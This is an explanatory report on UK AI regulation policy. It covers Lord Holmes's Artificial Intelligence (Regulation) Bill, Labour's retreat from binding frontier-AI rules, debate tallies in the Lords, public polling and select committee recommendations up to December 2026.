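- Stowell could not support the bill because she disagreed with the idea of an AI authority. She wanted stronger powers for existing regulators and safety tests for the riskiest models.
- Lord Vaizey, a former Conservative technology minister, thought it too early for an AI safety regulator. He believed that AI could develop largely through self-regulation, as the internet's technical standards had, and that the government should first sort out the roles of the many bodies it already had.
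- Harper opposed a single AI regulator but wanted a short Act requiring existing ones to adopt common principles.
- Markham thought it impossible for one regulator to cover every field from defence to education.
- Young of Acton preferred an international system, negotiated first with the United States and built into trade agreements.

Some of these objections do not apply to the bill, because the Authority would not replace existing regulators. They also do not amount to a case against legislation. Harper's short Act would bind regulators more tightly than Holmes's bill.

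### Labour's promise on frontier AI

Labour promised to regulate AI, but it never promised to do so by passing Holmes's bill. At second reading, Baroness Twycross, speaking for the party, welcomed the bill's principles but remained "open-minded" about the solution. She also said that a Labour government would "act decisively and not delay", and would require safety reports from companies developing frontier AI. At third reading, Lord Leong promised that Labour would "urgently introduce binding regulation".

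Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the party repeated the commitment in its first King's Speech that July. *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, a blog post by oliritchie, quotes the manifesto passage and urges the party to keep its word.

This promise barely overlaps with Holmes's bill. Labour's law would have applied to a few developers and the risks of building very capable models, while Holmes's would apply to every business that uses AI. Peers nevertheless tended to conflate the two. In June 2026 Harper referred to a dropped commitment "to legislate for a cross-sector approach", which Labour had not made, and Clement-Jones cited the manifesto when he called for a cross-sector framework.

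Labour gradually retreated from its own promise. In November 2025 Holmes asked when the government would publish its consultation on AI legislation and introduce a bill. Lloyd replied that she could not "confirm the timing of any such Bill", according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). The King's Speech of May 2026 did not include an AI bill.

Watson asked the following month why the government had dropped the policy. Lloyd had not explained by the end of her speech, so Harper pointed out that she had seven minutes left and asked again. Lloyd answered that regulators understood their sectors. That had been just as true in 2024, so it does not explain the change.

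Regulating AI at the point of use is also a poor answer to the risks of frontier AI, because some dangers arise when a company builds a model, before any bank or hospital has used it. The Bishop of Hereford had said in the same debate that the risks worrying experts were "systemic, and potentially catastrophic", and so did not belong to any one sector. Lloyd said that "most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use", which left room for exceptions, but she did not say what they were.

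### The government's position in December 2026

By the autumn, Labour had a new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, and the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, had a seat in cabinet. The government was struggling to agree how far its rules should go, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

On 12 October, Narayan (2026) promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary" but said that laws were not enough. He recalled that early factory laws had achieved little until Parliament created inspectors in 1833. His example is a good argument for expert institutions, but those inspectors had legal powers, whereas the AI Security Institute has no legal power to compel companies to cooperate. A peer had reminded ministers of this in July, according to Hansard.

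The same day, Narayan (2026) told MPs in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the government could not "rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks of their own technology. He was considering how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services, could cover AI cyber risks and the loss of control over AI systems. Twycross, by then a minister, made the same statement in the Lords.

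The government tabled its clause a week later. Its stated purpose was to understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith, in an opinion piece critical of the clause, described much broader powers. Ministers could make developers test their models and penalise those that refused. The law might cover a foreign developer as a critical supplier if, say, a British energy company used its model. Smith also objected that the clause had arrived too late for proper scrutiny. Like Holmes's bill, the clause left much to later regulations, but the government had the votes to pass it.

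Burnham gave priority to international agreement. On 30 November he appeared before the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the Prime Minister, and warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. The government published his two-page letter to the committee, Burnham's *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026), the same day. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" that he wanted countries to agree:

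- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and is kept from those who would misuse it.

Burnham hoped to make these the basis of a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027. He also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he chaired. The only bill in the announcement was the cyber security bill. He asked companies to be transparent and work with the AI Security Institute, but proposed no new law to require it.

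Six days later Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, rejected a British law that would require independent tests of frontier models. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he argued that such a law could restrict access to technology developed abroad, and that Britain could have only limited influence because the leading developers were in the United States and China. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear.

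His concern is reasonable because Britain depends on foreign models, but the evidence suggests the harm would be smaller than a general loss of access. Smith cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States. The EU still received most models on time despite its AI Act and other technology laws. A delay to one important model could matter more than those percentages suggest.

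Reynolds's position is also hard to reconcile with the October clause if, as Smith described it, the clause would let ministers demand tests from foreign developers. The two are consistent only if ministers saw a great difference between a power to demand tests in some cases and a duty to test every frontier model. Independent checking was one of Burnham's guardrails too. An international agreement would make it harder for a developer to avoid checks by withholding a model from Britain, but the countries where the developers are based would have to agree to it.

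The objection that regulation would reduce Britain's access to AI models is persuasive against only some provisions of Holmes's bill. A foreign developer might keep a model out of Britain to avoid handing over its training records, but a rule requiring a British retailer to appoint an AI officer would give it little reason to do so.

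## What the bill shows about demand for AI legislation

In June 2026 Lord Clement-Jones told ministers that "the House, the public and the experts have all called for" a cross-sector framework. There is good evidence that many politicians and much of the public want some AI law. The evidence of demand for a cross-sector law with a central body is more mixed, and there is very little sign of demand for Lord Holmes's particular text.

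### The second reading in March 2024

Twenty peers spoke at second reading, or 18 excluding Holmes and the minister, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2024). In the table, peers who "backed the bill" welcomed the bill itself, even if they wanted changes. Those under "aims only" praised its purpose but doubted the method or reserved judgement.

| Group | Backed the bill | Aims only | Neither |
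|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Labour | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Liberal Democrat | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Crossbench | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Ulster Unionist | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bishops | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 4 | 2 |

Two of these classifications are judgement calls. The Bishop of Worcester said he supported the bill's "ambitions", but he also saw advantages in its AI Authority. Lord Young of Cookham, counted here as a backer, called the bill "a heroic first shot" and was mainly interested in its plan to look for regulatory gaps. Classifying either of them differently would not change the overall result much.

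Several of the twelve backers treated the bill as a first draft. Lord Empey, the Ulster Unionist, said it needed refinement and would become law only if the government took it over. Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher and self-described "fan of the Bill", wanted its principles to cover children's rights and the loss of jobs to AI. She asked ministers to put its contents into the data protection bill then before Parliament if there was to be no AI bill. Clement-Jones called Holmes's bill "a really good start" but preferred a scheme recommended by a Commons committee, with rules graded by risk and extra rules for sectors such as finance.

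The speakers are also a poor sample of a House that then had roughly 800 members. They chose to come on a Friday to debate a subject that already interested them. Holmes had also sought support beforehand. Baroness Finlay, a crossbencher, thanked him for a meeting at which he had explained the bill in detail, and Young joked that he had picked up his knowledge by sitting every day between Holmes and Lord Kirkhope, another backer. A sceptic had little reason to give up a Friday to attack a bill that the government was already going to oppose. The courtesy customary in the Lords makes support look greater still. Even Baroness Stowell, who told Holmes she could not support his bill, congratulated him on his work.

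The unopposed third reading is even weaker evidence of demand. Opponents didn't need to force a vote, because the bill still had to pass the Commons.

### The cross-sector debate in June 2026

In the June 2026 debate, peers considered a different question, whether there was a case for any cross-sector AI bill. Hansard lists 18 speakers, or 16 excluding Holmes and the minister, Baroness Lloyd.

| Group | Backed a cross-sector law | Wanted other action | Opposed |
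|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Labour | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Liberal Democrat | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Crossbench | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Non-affiliated | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bishops | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 6 | 2 |

Half the speakers backed a cross-sector law, but few also asked for a central body. Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd said he would prefer a single regulator. Baroness Alexander, a Labour peer, asked whether ministers accepted the case for an oversight body, and Clement-Jones cited polling in favour of one. Lord Harper wanted a law but no single regulator. The other four did not ask for a body to coordinate regulators.

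Demand for Holmes's own text is even harder to find. No other speaker asked for AI responsible officers, and nobody, including Holmes, mentioned the bill that the Lords had passed two years earlier.

The two tallies cannot show whether support rose or fell, because the second debate addressed a different question and had mostly different speakers. Apart from Holmes, only Thomas and Clement-Jones spoke in both debates, and they took his side each time.

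### What peers wanted instead, or as well

Many of the June speakers used their two minutes to put forward proposals of their own:

- **A statutory AI Security Institute.** Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, warned that a future government could repurpose or close the institute overnight, because it is only a unit in a government department. His own proposed bill would make it an independent body that tests advanced models before and after release and advises Parliament as well as ministers.
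- **A commission on the Warnock model.** Baroness Harding, a Conservative, wanted an inquiry like the Warnock committee, which examined human embryology in the 1980s, followed by formal policy papers. Baroness Antrobus, a Labour peer, found this persuasive and thought AI in warfare unsuited to cross-sector rules.
- **Scrutiny by both Houses before legislation.** Lord McNally, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a cross-party committee to take evidence on a cross-sector bill. He had served on a similar one for the Communications Act 2003.
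- **Binding rules on frontier AI.** Lord Watson wanted the regulation of powerful models that Labour had promised. Alexander asked for compulsory testing of high-risk AI before release, the Bishop of Hereford for "guardrails at the point of development", and Lord Taylor of Warwick, a non-affiliated peer, for compulsory vetting of powerful new models.
- **Copyright enforcement.** Lord Black, a Conservative who chairs the News Media Association, wanted AI companies to disclose the identity and purpose of their crawlers, the programs that collect material from websites. Clement-Jones cited 274 licensing deals between content providers and AI developers as proof that paying for material is practical.

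Most of these ideas would need legislation other than Holmes's bill. Harding's commission would delay an Act for years, which is close to the opposite of what Holmes wanted. The greatest overlap with his bill is on copyright, but even there Black's first request was for ministers to enforce existing law.

Attention had shifted somewhat towards frontier AI. In March 2024 three of the 18 speakers (Stowell, Lord Fairfax and Baroness Twycross) wanted rules or tests aimed at the most capable models. In June 2026 five of 16 did, a small rise in a small sample. Five speakers in the 2026 debate, including the minister, mentioned Anthropic's Mythos, which had been released to selected partners only weeks before. Speakers still discussed everyday uses of AI. Thomas talked about legal work, Baroness Uddin about data in public services, and Holmes about job seekers and benefit claimants.

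The shift is easier to see outside the chamber. Watson said he was one of more than 100 members of both Houses who had joined a campaign by ControlAI, a group that wants binding regulation of the most powerful models. The campaign also warns about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to back a ban on superintelligence proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, presumably the Artificial Superintelligence Bill on Parliament's list. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government replied that this was not the right approach.

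Signing up to a campaign is easy, and these politicians were self-selected, like the Lords speakers. But there are many more of them, and they include MPs. They asked for controls on frontier AI that Holmes's bill does not contain.

### What the polls measured

Clement-Jones's claim about the public rests on polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society. In a nationally representative survey of 3,513 UK residents, published with the Alan Turing Institute in March 2025, 72% said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) describes the survey behind this much-quoted figure.

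NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* reports that the social research organisation carried out the survey in November 2024 on a probability-based panel, whose members are invited by random sampling. The method was sound because the result, unlike a count of Lords speeches, does not depend on who felt strongly enough to come forward.

The 72% who said that more law would make them more comfortable may still care far more about other issues, and they may be just as content with five narrow Acts as with one broad one. Other safeguards had nearly as much support. 65% said they would be more comfortable with a procedure for appealing against decisions, which Holmes's bill does not provide, and 61% with more information about how AI had contributed to those decisions.

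The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) explains that the survey also covered eight specific uses of AI. Only 18% of people had heard of AI being used to assess welfare benefits, while 93% had heard of driverless cars. This supports Holmes's complaint that AI affects people without their knowledge, but it also means that few respondents can have been thinking of his benefits case when they said they wanted laws.

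CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reports that 89% of people support an independent AI regulator "equipped with enforcement powers", based on polling it describes as nationally representative. This figure is more recent and more relevant to the question of a central body. Parker (2025) apparently presented the same research that December in *Great (public) expectations*. Parker works for the institute and was arguing for binding controls.

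The wording counts against using this figure as evidence of support for Holmes's bill, because his AI Authority would have no enforcement powers unless ministers added them later. The same problem applies to the earlier survey's finding that 88% think it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of a seriously harmful AI product, which the Authority could not do either. The public seems to want a stronger regulator than the one Holmes proposed.

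Neither figure shows whether people would still want regulation if they had to give something up for it. Another of the institute's findings, which Clement-Jones also quoted, comes closer. It found that 48% of people rejected lighter rules as a way to keep pace with other countries. That is far below 89%, though some of the other 52% presumably had no view rather than wanting lighter rules.

Distrust of AI does not imply support for any particular kind of law. In September 2025, the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, published polling with Ipsos in which 39% of people saw AI as a risk to the economy. The institute concluded that the government should strengthen existing regulators and avoid an all-encompassing AI bill, according to Hersey (2025), in *UK think tank calls for better-resourced regulators not new legislation for AI*.

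The only public test of support for Holmes's own bill was a petition on Parliament's website. Asplen-Taylor, in *Government to support the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, asked ministers to back the bill, using some of Holmes's phrases, such as "Our data, our decisions, our AI futures". In June 2026, the petition had 36 signatures and was due to close on 16 September. It needed 10,000 for a government response and 100,000 to be considered for a debate.

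The petition's 36 signatures do not show that people disliked the bill, because petitions grow mainly through publicity and hardly anyone can have known about this one. The bill had also lapsed in April, so by June ministers had no bill to support.

### Two committees and their proposals

Select committees offer better evidence than either debate, because their members hear witnesses before they reach a view. The Joint Committee on Human Rights has twelve members, drawn from both Houses, three parties and the crossbenches. Its inquiry lasted more than a year, with ten evidence sessions and over 70 written submissions. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, the committee called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. A human rights committee will look hardest at threats to rights, but its recommendation is still the strongest evidence of parliamentary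 demand for a cross-sector law with a central body.

The committee's diagnosis is very close to Holmes's. It found that many regulators deal with some of the harms from AI but "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI", which leaves gaps where people cannot get redress.

The committee's remedy is much tougher than Holmes's. The regulator would write codes of practice, set transparency requirements and punish wrongdoing, according to UK Parliament. Rijo (2026) reported in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that it could also pull systems off the market. Holmes's bill gives his Authority none of these powers. The committee's regulator would also be the main place to raise concerns about AI, a role his bill gives to nobody.

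The committee would base duties on risk. Uses such as shopping would face light requirements, while systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need prior approval. Holmes's bill makes no such distinction. The committee also wanted to ban some uses, including software that infers people's emotions. According to Rijo, the ban would also cover developing very powerful AI that could escape human control.

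The group Human Rights Solidarity referred to Holmes's bill in a submission to the committee, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] 2024-26 Alert Sample*. But the bill seems to have had little influence on the committee's conclusions. Neither the summary of the committee's report nor its announcement mentions the bill, though the committee did point to Labour's promise in the 2024 King's Speech and suggested the EU's AI Act as a starting point for companies' duties.

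A Commons committee took a different approach two months later. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for frontier AI, including the lack of compulsory incident reporting and of legal powers to access models or halt deployment. Holmes's accredited auditors might partly fill another gap, the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims, but most of the ten would remain. The committee thought no single approach was enough and suggested combining five, including targeted legislation, a duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention. It was therefore asking for a good deal of AI law, but not for one Act to cover everything.

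Policy Connect's *An Ethical AI Future* proposes the closest match to Holmes's Authority, a central body set up by statute to bring the existing regulators together and to find and fill the gaps between them. But this body would have "strong regulatory authority", so Policy Connect too wants a more powerful one than Holmes put in his bill.

### Whether the bill changed policy

There is no direct evidence that the bill changed government policy. The clearest borrowing was by Holmes, who drew on the government's White Paper for his principles. Of the government's later plans, its proposed sandbox powers most resemble the bill, but Britain had sandboxes before the bill, and Lloyd presented the powers as a way to support growth, without mentioning the bill.

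Even the more recent pressure from Parliament had produced little by early December 2026. The government's reply to the Joint Committee was due on 14 November but had not appeared when campaigners wrote to Burnham to complain, according to the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).
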